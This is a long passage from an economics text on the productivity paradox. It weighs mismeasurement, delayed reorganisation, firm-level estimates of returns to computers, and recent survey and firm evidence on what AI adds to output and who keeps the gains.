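Insurance output is hard to define. If an insurer collects $1,000 in premiums and pays $700 in claims, its output could be counted as $1,000 of cover, $300 of administration, or peace of mind that nobody has priced. If a computer helps it reject $50 of those claims, the second measure rises to $350 even though customers have gained nothing. In health care, the number of operations doesn't show whether patients recover. A scanner that makes an exploratory operation unnecessary lowers the count but leaves the patient better off. The equipment is also hard to price. Byrne and colleagues found that official price indexes for most specialised electronics, a group that includes laboratory equipment, had risen since the late 1990s. Yet the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $1 million in 2008 to $1,000 in 2015.

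Better measurement does not always reveal more output. In banking, Triplett preferred the alternative measures that researchers had built, but one of them showed multifactor productivity falling during a period when the official measure of labour productivity rose sharply. He also reported Stiroh's finding that multifactor productivity growth fell in computer-using industries as their computer capital grew. Uncounted output could explain this, but the same thing happened in industries such as stone, clay and glass, whose products are much easier to count.

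Triplett judged seven explanations in all. Only the third and fourth are about missing output in the industries that use computers.

| Explanation | Triplett's assessment |
|---|---|
| Computers are too small a part of the capital stock to matter much | Right about output growth, but says little about multifactor productivity |
| Official indexes exaggerate how fast computers get cheaper | No serious evidence for it |
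| The industries that use computers most have badly measured output | Probably hides some gains, but not enough to resolve the paradox |
| Statistics omit convenience and ease of use | Partly true, but the amount is unknown |
| The gains will come later, as with electricity | Doubtful, because computer prices behaved so differently |
| Computers are less productive than people think | Opinion is divided and there is little research |
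| There is no paradox, because people count new products when they should look at the rate of increase | Helps to explain why the paradox seemed convincing |

The last explanation is a useful check on impressions, because productivity growth is a rate, and an increase in the number of new products does not show that the rate has risen. An average American grocery shop stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Shoppers in 1994 saw more variety than ever, but the number of products had only about doubled since 1972, after roughly quadrupling in the previous 24 years.

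### Did the errors grow?

Even a large measurement error cannot explain a slowdown if the error was just as large before the slowdown began. Suppose that statisticians miss one percentage point of growth every year, and measured growth drops from 3 to 1.5 per cent. True growth has then dropped from 4 to 2.5 per cent, the same fall of 1.5 points. To account for the whole slowdown, the error would have to rise from 1 point to 2.5.

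Triplett applied this test to the slowdown of the 1970s. The Boskin Commission, which examined the American consumer price index for the Senate, had estimated that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with services responsible for about 0.4 points. But Triplett found little evidence that the error had increased after 1973, and services had not grown enough as a share of the economy to account for the slowdown. Any increase in the error would also have been gradual, whereas productivity slowed abruptly.

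Byrne and colleagues ran the test in much more detail on the slowdown after 2004, when growth in output per hour in American business fell by more than 1¾ percentage points a year. They built alternative price indexes for IT equipment and software going back to the 1940s to compare the error across periods. From 1995 to 2004, the official index fell by 6.1 per cent a year and their most generous alternative by 11.2 per cent. From 2004 to 2014, the official index fell by 1.4 per cent a year and the alternative by 5.9 per cent. The gap was about 5 points in the first period and 4.5 in the second, so the error was serious but did not grow.

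The error for computers alone grew from 8 points a year to 12, but by then the United States imported about nine-tenths of its computers. If statisticians underestimate the quality of an imported computer, they understate investment and imports by the same amount, and the two mistakes cancel out in domestic output. After all their corrections, including rough ones for online shopping and internet quality, Byrne and colleagues found a slightly larger slowdown in labour productivity than the official figures showed.

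Correcting the price of equipment does even less to raise total factor productivity, because equipment is an output in the year a firm buys it and an input for years afterwards. Suppose investment is 20 per cent of output, capital earns 30 per cent of income, and statisticians miss one percentage point a year of growth in investment. Measured output growth is then 0.2 points too low. In the long run, measured capital growth is also one point too low, so capital's contribution to output growth is understated by 0.3 points. Fixing both errors lowers total factor productivity growth by 0.1 points.

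The slowdown also reached retailing, wholesaling and manufacturing, where statisticians can measure output fairly well, so mismeasured output in banks and hospitals alone is unlikely to explain it. Byrne and colleagues were less sure about the newest IT spending, because by 2014 about 68 per cent of it went to software and specialised equipment, whose prices are the hardest to track.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson calculated that American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. That is $8,400 a person. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, people in 2015 must have enjoyed unmeasured benefits of this size that they did not already enjoy in 2004.

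He looked for the missing output in several ways. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he examined, and the slowdown was no larger where more households had broadband or where IT industries were larger. Most estimates of what internet access was worth to consumers, beyond what they paid, were a small fraction of the missing output. The largest estimate counted the time people spend online and valued every leisure hour at the average after-tax wage. It came to $842 billion, less than a third of the total. To account for the missing output, the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to grow by about 380 per cent over 11 years, but their measured growth was 64 per cent.

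The last test compared total income with total output, which should be equal. If firms were paying staff to make things that they then gave away, recorded income would exceed recorded output. Recorded income was indeed higher, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages. Syverson regarded none of these tests as decisive on its own. The size of the missing sum is harder to dispute than the comparison of countries, which is probably the weakest test because broadband access is a crude guide to how much unmeasured benefit people get from it.

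The unmeasured gains may still be important. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year for 30 years, the country would be about a third richer than its records show, even though the annual error never grew. The tests weaken the case for mismeasurement as an explanation for a slowdown, but they don't show how much computers have improved people's lives.

### Free services and AI

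Byrne and colleagues treated the benefits of Google and Facebook as real but outside the business economy. People mainly spend time rather than money on these services, as they do when they watch television or play football with their children. A free map that makes a walk more pleasant benefits society, but that doesn't mean firms produce more with the same resources.

Researchers have since tried to value such gains by offering people money to give up online services. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, found that the median person would want about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. That is twice the missing output per person in Syverson's calculation, and far above the estimates available to him. But it is the value of having search engines at all, and people were already using them in 2004.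 Some of the value also comes from using search at work, where it may already raise measured output.

*GDP-B*, a related paper by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019), estimated that counting Facebook, which launched in 2004, would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. This is a lot for one company, but less than a tenth of the 1.5-point slowdown that Syverson tried to explain.

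*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) used the same approach to estimate that American users of generative AI gained $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. That is about a third of one per cent of GDP, or about half the productivity gain that Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade. The two figures do not conflict, because his forecast does not count benefits of this kind. However, the estimate can include gains that come at other people's expense. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish a job application may value it highly because it helps them beat other applicants, and adding up such valuations leaves out what the other applicants lose.

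### The electric factory

The case for delay rests largely on Paul David's comparison of computers with electricity. Thomas Edison opened central stations for electric lighting in 1881, but at the end of the decade electric motors supplied less than 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. David put their share at roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. It did not pass 50 per cent until the 1920s. By 1930 it was 80 per cent, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

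Productivity followed the same timetable. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the capital and labour used. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, as David and Gavin Wright reported in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

The delay had to do with how factories were built. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. To keep the machines close to the source of power, owners stacked them in buildings of several storeys, strong enough to bear the weight. When electric motors arrived, many factories used one to drive a whole group of machines, an arrangement called group drive. It kept much of the old system of shafts and belts and added the cost of the motors.

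The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up cheaper buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electric drive saved energy but, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same capital and labour. Few owners would demolish a usable factory to get this benefit, so many waited until it wore out.

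David thought that computers in the late 1980s were at about the stage electric motors had reached around 1900. Computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. He also likened the way many firms used personal computers to group drive. These firms put the computers on employees' desks as terminals for the old mainframe, so they paid for both systems and worked much as before.

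Triplett rejected the comparison with electricity. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, and electricity had no comparable fall in price. Because electricity stayed expensive, old water-powered mills kept running and electricity spread first to new uses. Computers soon became so cheap that they replaced mechanical calculators. Firms also computerised their most valuable tasks first, so Triplett expected each later use to be worth less than the one before. He therefore saw no reason why waiting would bring larger gains.

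David answered that electricity had become cheap quickly once the technology matured, with prices falling by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. He compared this with an estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993. That comparison depends heavily on the years chosen. His better argument was that the price of power did not determine the pace, because the slow part was changing everything around it. Triplett's reasoning holds for tasks that firms computerise one at a time, but it is less convincing where the benefit appears only once every piece is in place, as in a factory that cannot be rearranged until the last belt has gone.

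*Gains from factory electrification* notes that the factory-by-factory records of the American manufacturing census were destroyed, so economists have had to work mostly from totals for whole industries. David also warned against reading the historical comparison as a forecast. It showed that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to follow, and he thought firms might well spend heavily on dead ends.

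### Computers and reorganisation

If David was right, computers should do more for firms that reorganise around them, and the benefit should grow with time. Studies of individual firms support both predictions.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, combined records of large American firms' computers with a survey of how the firms organised work. Firms with more computers also tended to have self-managing teams, leave more decisions to ordinary employees and hire more skilled staff. Computers added more to output in firms that combined them with these working practices and skilled staff. Economists call such investments complementary because each is worth more when the others are present. This does not prove that reorganising caused the gain, since a well-run firm may be good at choosing both its computers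 and its teams.

*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared the short-term and long-term gains from computers at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, firms that added computers gained about as much output as the computers cost them. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. The longer period probably includes the benefits of training and new processes that the firms had also paid for. If so, the larger gain overstates the rise in returns, because the computers were only part of the investment. Some of the increase may also be statistical, because errors in a firm's computer records can hide the effects of one year's change but matter less over seven years.

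### The productivity J-curve

Accountants mostly record the work of reorganising as an ordinary expense. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later.

A firm might have 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and instead rebuild the firm's processes around a new technology. Annual sales fall from $10 million to $9.5 million while the number of workers stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. But if the five workers' new work is worth as much as the goods they would otherwise have made, they produce $500,000 of new processes a year, and the firm's true output has not changed.

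In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new processes let every worker produce 10 per cent more.

| | Before | Rebuilding, two years | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Workers rebuilding processes | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sales, per year | $10.0m | $9.5m | $11.0m |
| Uncounted new processes, per year | – | $0.5m | – |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $95,000 | $110,000 |
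| Output per worker, counting the new processes | $100,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| The same, less the yearly cost of the processes | $100,000 | $100,000 | $108,000 |

Measured productivity jumps by almost 16 per cent in the third year, from $95,000 to $110,000, although actual output per worker has risen by 10 per cent. Even the 10 per cent overstates the improvement in efficiency, because the firm now uses processes that cost $1 million to build. If they must earn 20 per cent a year to cover wear and a normal return, $200,000 of the extra $1 million in sales pays for them. The remaining $800,000, or 8 per cent, is the gain in total factor productivity. A statistician who does not know the processes exist will credit the firm with the full 10 per cent.

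Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of this effect for American computers and software. They inferred the uncounted investment from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm that has built useful processes than for its recorded assets alone. They concluded that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed. But investors also pay more for a firm that can overcharge its customers or has captured its rivals' market, so a high share price alone can't distinguish real gains from transfers.

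This effect does not explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. Byrne and colleagues added a wide range of uncounted investment to the accounts, including training, reorganisation and branding, and also corrected the figures for equipment and software. Together, these changes made the slowdown in total factor productivity a few hundredths of a percentage point larger.

There is now evidence of a J-curve for AI in individual factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They found that adopting AI lowered productivity and profits at first. The factories also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were changing how they produced things, not just trying out software. The losses fell mainly on older businesses.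 About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured management practices, such as regularly monitoring production.

Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster later on. If some adopters reorganised badly and closed, the later part of the curve overstates the growth a new adopter should expect. The data also cover AI used in production before generative AI spread, so they are only a rough guide to what chatbots and software agents will do in an office.

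### How long to wait

If the new processes in the example turn out to be useless, sales go back to $10 million in the third year and the firm has lost its $1 million. A firm's early losses, like weak national figures, are therefore consistent with either a mistaken investment or a J-curve. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt, whom David quotes, complained that "the long run" is uncomfortably vague.

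The delay argument can still be tested, because it has implications for the present as well as the future. If a firm is 5 per cent less productive because it is rebuilding, about 5 per cent of its resources must be going into the rebuilding. Those resources should appear in its payroll, training budget and consultants' bills. If they do not, something else is lowering its productivity.

Across a whole economy, uncounted work must also keep increasing to hide growth year after year. If firms move five workers in a hundred to uncounted work, measured productivity falls once. If the same five are still doing that work the next year, measured growth returns to normal. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for two decades, firms would have to move another worker in each hundred every year, until a fifth of the workforce was rebuilding processes. So the J-curve can plausibly explain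 a few poor years at the start of a technology, but hardly the whole period from 1973 to 1995.

The expected lag depends on the precedent chosen. Electricity took about four decades to transform factories, and if AI is allowed as long, the claim that its gains are merely delayed can't be tested until the 2060s. The firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied saw much larger gains within five to seven years. Generative AI reached most firms after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so on that timetable, firms that adopted it in 2023 and reorganised should be clearly ahead of similar firms that did not between 2028 and 2030. If they are not, or if their lead consists only of sales taken from competitors, the delay argument will have failed its most reasonable test.

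In *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (1994), the sociologist Paul Attewell objected that the learning may never end. He described clerical staff who learned to edit text on Wang machines, then on personal computers running WordStar, and then in WordPerfect, all within five to ten years. Each change made much of what they knew useless. In his study of 187 firms in the New York area, the average program in use was only three to four years old. He blamed software companies, which need to sell new versions to existing customers, and purchasing managers, who compare lists of features but seldom use the programs themselves.

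In the example, this would mean the five workers never return to their old jobs. As soon as they have rebuilt the firm's processes around one system, the firm replaces it with another that is no better for the work but takes just as much learning. The other 95 workers produce $110,000 each, so sales settle at $10.45 million instead of $11 million. More than half the gain is permanently lost, though the firm still expects to recover it.

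Attewell wrote just before the surge of the late 1990s, when productivity rose across much of American business even though firms kept replacing their software. That counts against the idea that relearning cancels the whole gain, but a smaller permanent loss could still lower the level of productivity without stopping its growth. Firms could test for a permanent loss by recording the hours staff spend learning new systems. Those hours should fall a few years after adoption if the loss is temporary, but not if Attewell was right. As Triplett observed, however, most organisations record only the direct costs of an upgrade, and the time of the people who have to use it probably costs far more.

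## Estimating what a firm's computers add to its output

Growth accounting relies on an assumption about how much computers contribute to output, but economists can estimate the contribution from the records of individual firms. If computers are productive, firms with more of them should produce more than their staff and other equipment can explain.

### From a regression to a return

The calculation starts with a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to the resources it uses. Most studies use a form called Cobb–Douglas:

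*output = A × (IT capital)ᵇ × (other capital)ᶜ × (labour)ᵈ*

A captures whatever else makes a firm productive, such as good management. Nobody knows the exponents in advance. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into a sum:

*log output = log A + b × log IT capital + c × log other capital + d × log labour*

Economists convert sales and inputs to constant prices, then run a regression, which finds the values of b, c and d that best fit the records of all the firms. They usually let A vary by industry and year, so that they do not compare a steelworks with a supermarket, or a boom with a recession.

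The number they want is b, the output elasticity of IT. It is the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1 per cent more IT capital and the same amount of everything else. Dividing it by the size of the IT stock relative to output gives the return:

*extra output a year per dollar of IT = output elasticity ÷ (IT stock ÷ yearly output)*

If a firm has a yearly output of $100 million and $2.5 million of IT, in an industry where the elasticity is 0.02, then 1 per cent more IT costs $25,000 and raises yearly output by 0.02 per cent, or $20,000. Each extra dollar of IT therefore adds 80 cents of output a year.

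The return of 80 cents per dollar is gross, so it doesn't subtract the equipment's loss of value. If a computer is obsolete after three years, it loses about 33 cents per dollar each year, which leaves 47 cents. On Oliner and Sichel's figures, a personal computer lost about 64 cents per dollar in 1997, which would leave only 16. A gross return of 80 per cent may therefore be quite ordinary for a computer, though it would be astonishing for a building.

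The effect is also hard to detect. With an elasticity of 0.02, a firm with twice as many computers as an otherwise identical rival produces only 1.4 per cent more. A single large contract or strike can change a year's sales by more than that.

### The early studies

In 1988 Gary Loveman estimated a production function for 60 business units, mostly large divisions of American and European manufacturers, using records from 1978 to 1984. Attewell recounts that most versions of Loveman's equation showed no gain from IT, and that the units that invested most in it did no better. Anitesh Barua and two colleagues used the same data to look for benefits at an earlier stage, such as better product quality or faster turnover of stock. Brynjolfsson reports that they found improvements in three of the five measures they examined, but the effects were generally too small to change a unit's return on assets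 or market share.

Ernst Berndt and Catherine Morrison compared 20 American manufacturing industries using data from 1976 to 1986 and a broad definition of IT that included communications equipment and photocopiers. More IT was associated with lower labour productivity and lower multifactor productivity, and in most of their tests it had no significant relationship with profit. In a related paper they estimated that an extra dollar of IT was worth only about 80 cents to the manufacturers that bought it. This figure compares the benefit with the full cost, unlike the 80 cents a year in the example above, so it means that manufacturers had bought too much.

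Paul Strassmann, a consultant, found no link between computers and performance in several sets of published data. He suspected that the usual measures of performance were flawed, so he designed his own and surveyed 292 businesses, most of them manufacturers. He still found no relationship between IT spending and productivity, and the most productive businesses spent less on IT than average ones. However, these results are simple correlations, which do not hold a firm's other resources constant, so they are weaker evidence than estimates from a production function.

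Peter Weill's study was small but more detailed. He followed 33 business units in the valve industry from 1982 to 1987, and he too found no significant relationship between total IT spending and performance. He then divided the spending by purpose. Transactional systems, which handled work such as taking orders and paying bills, made up 22 per cent of IT spending. They were associated with a higher return on assets and fewer office staff relative to sales. Informational systems, such as email and accounting, showed no payoff. Strategic systems, which firms bought to increase sales or market share, showed none either, and at first they seemed to reduce performance on two measures.

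Weill's strategic systems were meant to win business. If they had taken sales from other valve makers, the units that spent most on them should have done better than the rest. Those units did not, either because the systems did not work or because rivals had responded with similar ones. Thirty-three units are too few to tell which, and Attewell notes that Weill did not report the size of the gain from transactional systems.

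### A larger sample

In *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems* (1993), Brynjolfsson and Hitt applied much the same equation to far more data. They matched an annual survey of computer managers with the published accounts of the managers' firms, which gave them 1,121 yearly records from 367 large American firms between 1987 and 1991. They left out financial and telecommunications firms, whose output or computers were too hard to measure. The 367 firms' combined output in 1991 was about $1.8 trillion. The equation had separate terms for computers, other capital, computer staff, and all other labour and expenses.

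| | Manufacturing | Manufacturing and services |
|---|---|---|
| Output elasticity of computers | 0.0126 | 0.0169 |
| Computer stock as a share of yearly output | 2.18% | 2.09% |
| Gross return on computers, per year | 58% | 81% |
| Return if computers last seven years | 44% | 67% |
| Return if computers last three years | 25% | 48% |
| Gross return on other capital, per year | 5.4% | 6.3% |

They concluded that the paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least among these firms, and published the work in 1996 as *Paradox Lost?*.

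Even with this many records, the estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent range for the gross return of about 16 to 100 per cent in manufacturing and about 40 to 121 per cent in the full sample. Brynjolfsson and Hitt could therefore rule out that computers added nothing, but they could be less certain that manufacturers' computers had paid for themselves. A return of 16 per cent, the low end of the manufacturing range, would barely cover depreciation if computers lose their value over seven years.

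Brynjolfsson and Hitt's main result held up when they varied their assumptions. The survey recorded how many personal computers and terminals each firm had, but not what they were worth. Valuing each one at $6,000 instead of nothing lowered the return in manufacturing from 58 to 42 per cent. When they analysed each year separately, so that errors in tracking prices from one year to the next could not affect the result, the return in manufacturing ranged from 18 to 73 per cent. In the full sample it was above 100 per cent in every year.

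### Why the answers differed

Sample size explains much of the difference from Loveman's result. He found no evidence of a gain, but his 60 business units belonged to only 20 firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculated that his margin of error was more than 300 percentage points in either direction. His estimate was therefore too imprecise to detect a return of 81 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt also studied a later period. They estimated that their firms had at least ten times as much computing power as comparable firms in the earlier studies. They also thought that firms had needed time to reorganise and to cut the waste that computers had at first allowed. If this learning explained the whole difference in results, returns should have kept rising, but the elasticity in the full sample fell from 0.024 in 1989 to 0.012 in 1991. The mix of firms changed from year to year, but returns also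 fell between 1989 and 1990 among firms that stayed in the sample.

Price indexes could explain the contrast with Berndt and Morrison. If a manufacturer uses computers to deliver its goods faster, customers may switch to it from slower rivals. Its sales then rise relative to theirs, so a comparison of firms shows a gain. But if customers spend no more in total and the price index isn't adjusted for delivery times, the industry's measured output does not change. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that data on individual firms can therefore reveal improvements that industry figures miss.

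Neither approach helps much with banks, because their output is hard to define. Timothy Bresnahan avoided the problem in a 1986 study by looking at how much more computing financial firms bought as its price fell between 1958 and 1982. He used this to infer what computing was worth to them, and concluded that mainframes had brought the industry and its customers benefits worth at least 1.5 to 2 times what the machines cost. Attewell objected that this assumes buyers knew what they would gain, when many were only hoping for a gain. The method also has trouble with arms races, since a bank that needs a mainframe only to keep up with its rivals will still be willing to pay for it.

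### How the estimate can mislead

A regression shows that firms with more computers produce more, but good management could cause both. Brynjolfsson and Hitt sorted the manufacturers in their sample by how well shareholders had done. The gross return on computers was 100 per cent in the most successful third, 39 per cent in the middle third and 23 per cent in the least successful. They took this as a sign that better firms use computers better, but one would also expect this pattern if successful firms simply had more money to spend on computers.

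To check whether a good year's sales had led firms to buy computers, Brynjolfsson and Hitt repeated the analysis using only the part of each firm's inputs that could be predicted from the previous year's figures. The estimated effect of computers rose. But a well-run firm is usually well run in both years, so this does not rule out good management as the cause. A better test compares each firm with its own past, which cancels out any lasting advantage. They had too little data for that in 1993. Their later study of 527 firms looked at changes within firms and still found gains, so lasting differences between firms are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

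Uncounted spending can also inflate the estimated return. If every dollar of computers needs another dollar of software and training, 80 cents of extra output is a 40 per cent return on the two dollars spent. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that including software and other missing equipment would roughly double their measure of computer capital. The return hardly changed if they also subtracted this spending from the firms' other expenses, but otherwise it fell to 28 per cent in manufacturing and 39 per cent in the full sample. If all of this equipment lasted only three years, the manufacturers would have lost money on it, and the return in the full sample would be about 6 per cent, no better than on other capital.

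Sales taken from rivals can look like higher productivity, which is the most important threat to these estimates for Solow's question. Economists usually measure a firm's output by its revenue, since few firms publish quantities. Suppose two hotels in a town each have 100 rooms, 20 staff and 60 guests a night, who each pay $100. One hotel buys booking software and wins ten guests a night from the other, so it now takes in $7,000 a night and its rival $5,000. A researcher comparing them would find that the hotel with the software produces 40 per cent more with the same number of rooms and staff, even though the town has no more guests than before.

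In the earlier example, the workshop that won customers also needed more hours to make the extra chairs, so its output per hour stayed the same and this error would not arise. The error is most likely where a firm can serve another customer at little extra cost, as in hotels, airlines, software and banking. It can also arise when firms use computers to charge higher prices.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt knew that computers might move customers between firms, and they presented this as a weakness of industry figures, which can hide what individual firms gain. That is a good reason for a manager to prefer firm data, but anyone who wants to know whether the country is richer needs the industry figures too. Still, the combination of Berndt and Morrison's poor results for industries and good results for firms could be explained equally well by price indexes that miss better service or by firms taking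 one another's sales.

Some industry evidence favours a real gain. Donald Siegel and Zvi Griliches found that multifactor productivity grew faster in the 1980s in industries that invested more in computers, though they warned that the government had not defined some industries consistently over time. A more direct test would add rivals' computers to the regression. If computers mainly shift customers from one firm to another, a firm's output should fall when its rivals buy more of them.

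### What executives report about AI

To study AI, researchers have often asked the people who run firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey counted machine learning and robotics as AI, along with text generators, and 69 per cent of firms used at least one kind.

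Yet 89 per cent of the firms reported that AI had not affected their labour productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The share was 91 per cent in the United States and Germany, 89 per cent in Britain and 79 per cent in Australia. More than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment.

To calculate an average effect, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain, below 5 per cent, as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent, and gave losses the same values with a minus sign. The average was a gain of 0.29 per cent over the three years. This could be slightly too low, because an executive whose firm had gained half a per cent might well have answered "no impact". The executives expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and 2.3 per cent in the United States.

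Executives in these surveys have forecast their own firms' sales and employment well, which gives their answers some weight. But they can't check their estimates of AI's effect against the accounts a year later, as they can with a sales forecast, because the accounts don't show what the firm would have sold without AI.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, in the same months. Asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, the executives gave an average answer of 1.8 per cent. Their separate answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied an average rise in revenue per worker of only 0.6 per cent. On this second measure, at least three-quarters of the firms had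 gained nothing.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging behind real improvements. They point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are about the same size as the revenue gains those executives expect in 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same people, so they cannot confirm the lag. The executives may instead have been too optimistic about AI, or their staff may have saved time that the firm has not yet put to use.

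Revenue per worker has the same weakness here as in the hotel example. The firms with the largest gains tended to have invested in AI to develop new products or to reach and serve customers better, rather than to cut costs. A new product may well be a real gain. Reaching customers better may mean finding people who would otherwise have gone without, or finding customers before a competitor does. Both surveys ended in January 2026, so they do not cover AI systems released since then.

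### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Other researchers compare the records of firms that use AI with those of firms that do not. This raises the problem of good management again, which does not always bias the result in the same direction. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with higher productivity were more likely to use AI, which would make AI look better than it is. But in American manufacturing, plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 were less likely to use AI by 2021, according to a research round-up from the Technology Policy Institute (2026).

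Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to avoid this problem with data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They used the adoption rate among similar American firms in place of each European firm's own decision to adopt AI. A European manager's talent cannot affect how many American firms use AI, so it should not distort the result. They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent. Employment did not change in the short term, wages rose, and medium-sized and large firms gained most.

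This is the strongest positive result so far, but it holds only if the kinds of firm that took up AI early in America were not pulling ahead in Europe for some other reason, such as heavy investment in software. The method also does not show where the extra output came from. If productivity rose by 4 per cent with the same number of staff, the firms must have produced or earned about 4 per cent more, and some of that gain may have come at the expense of competitors that had not adopted AI.

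In China, the benefit of AI depended on a firm's technical field. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They judged how ready a field was for AI by how often its patents also involved AI. Firms with strong AI capabilities became more productive in fields that were ready, but gained little elsewhere. In drug discovery, for example, early attempts to use AI often failed because the biological data were scattered or inaccessible, a problem no single company could fix.

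However, McElheran and colleagues found that American factories became less productive at first when they adopted AI, as the previous section described. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024. The study did not measure output, so Danish firms could have produced more with the same staff at the same pay.

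These studies cover different technologies as well as different places. A camera that detects faulty parts on a production line has little in common with a program that drafts emails, so an average effect of "AI" across all the studies would not mean much.

### Why faster tasks may not show up in a firm's results

Experiments on single tasks have found much larger gains. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite a study of customer support agents at a software company, who became 15 per cent more productive with an AI assistant. The least skilled gained up to 36 per cent, and the most experienced very little. These results are compatible with a small effect on the whole firm, partly because support may be a small share of its work. Agents who handle 15 per cent more enquiries an hour need 13 per cent fewer hours for the same work. If support takes up a tenth of the firm's hours, the firm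 saves 1.3 per cent of its total hours.

The gain from AI also depends on how much people use it. The executives in the four-country survey used it for about an hour and a half a week on average. If it made them 15 per cent more productive during that time, they would get about 0.6 per cent more done in a 40-hour week.

Researchers also tend to choose tasks that suit AI and are easy to score, but real jobs include other tasks too. In an experiment that Cho and colleagues describe, AI improved management consultants' performance on tasks within its abilities, but consultants who used it on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The experiment dates from 2023, and current systems can do much more, but people still have to judge when to rely on them.

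A firm also has to make use of the time it saves. Support agents who answer enquiries faster do not necessarily help it sell more software. The firm gains if it needs fewer agents, gives them other useful work or keeps customers who would have left. Since more than 90 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment, few can have turned the saved hours into a smaller payroll. Some of the time may go into extra checking and paperwork. In other cases the next step limits output, as when programmers write code faster but reviewers work no faster.

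A real gain of 1.3 per cent is easy to miss. If firms' productivity typically differs by 30 per cent from what their resources would predict, a comparison of 500 firms that use AI with 500 that do not has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. It would take about ten times as many firms to distinguish the gain from zero, and then only barely. A small study that finds no effect, such as Loveman's study of computers, is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

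Finally, competition can keep a gain from showing up in revenue, just as it kept the workshops' gain from showing up in their profits. If every software company cuts its support costs and passes the saving on in lower prices, each company's revenue per worker may stay the same or fall, and surveys of executives about revenue do not correct for the lower prices.

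## Finding who keeps the gain

The two workshops showed that a firm's productivity and profit can change separately. In a second example, one firm cuts its costs before its rival does. Two couriers in the same city each deliver 1,000 parcels a day. Each delivery takes 15 minutes of work at $40 an hour, so the labor costs $10, and the price is $11. The remaining dollar pays for the vans and gives the owners just enough to make the business worth running.

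Both couriers then install route-planning software, which costs too little to matter here. It cuts the work to 12 minutes a parcel and the cost to $8 a parcel. The couriers compete for contracts until the price falls to $9. Each still makes $1,000 a day but now delivers five parcels per hour of work instead of four, and customers save a total of $4,000 a day.

Suppose instead that one courier uses software to find its rival's customers and takes 400 parcels a day from that rival. Each parcel still takes 15 minutes. The first courier's profit rises by 40 per cent and its rival's falls by the same amount, but no parcel costs less to deliver.

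| | Before | One courier cuts costs | Both cut costs | One wins customers at unchanged cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First courier's cost per parcel | $10 | $8 | $8 | $10 |
| Price per parcel | $11 | $11 | $9 | $11 |
| First courier's parcels per hour | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| First courier's daily profit | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Rival's daily profit | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $600 |
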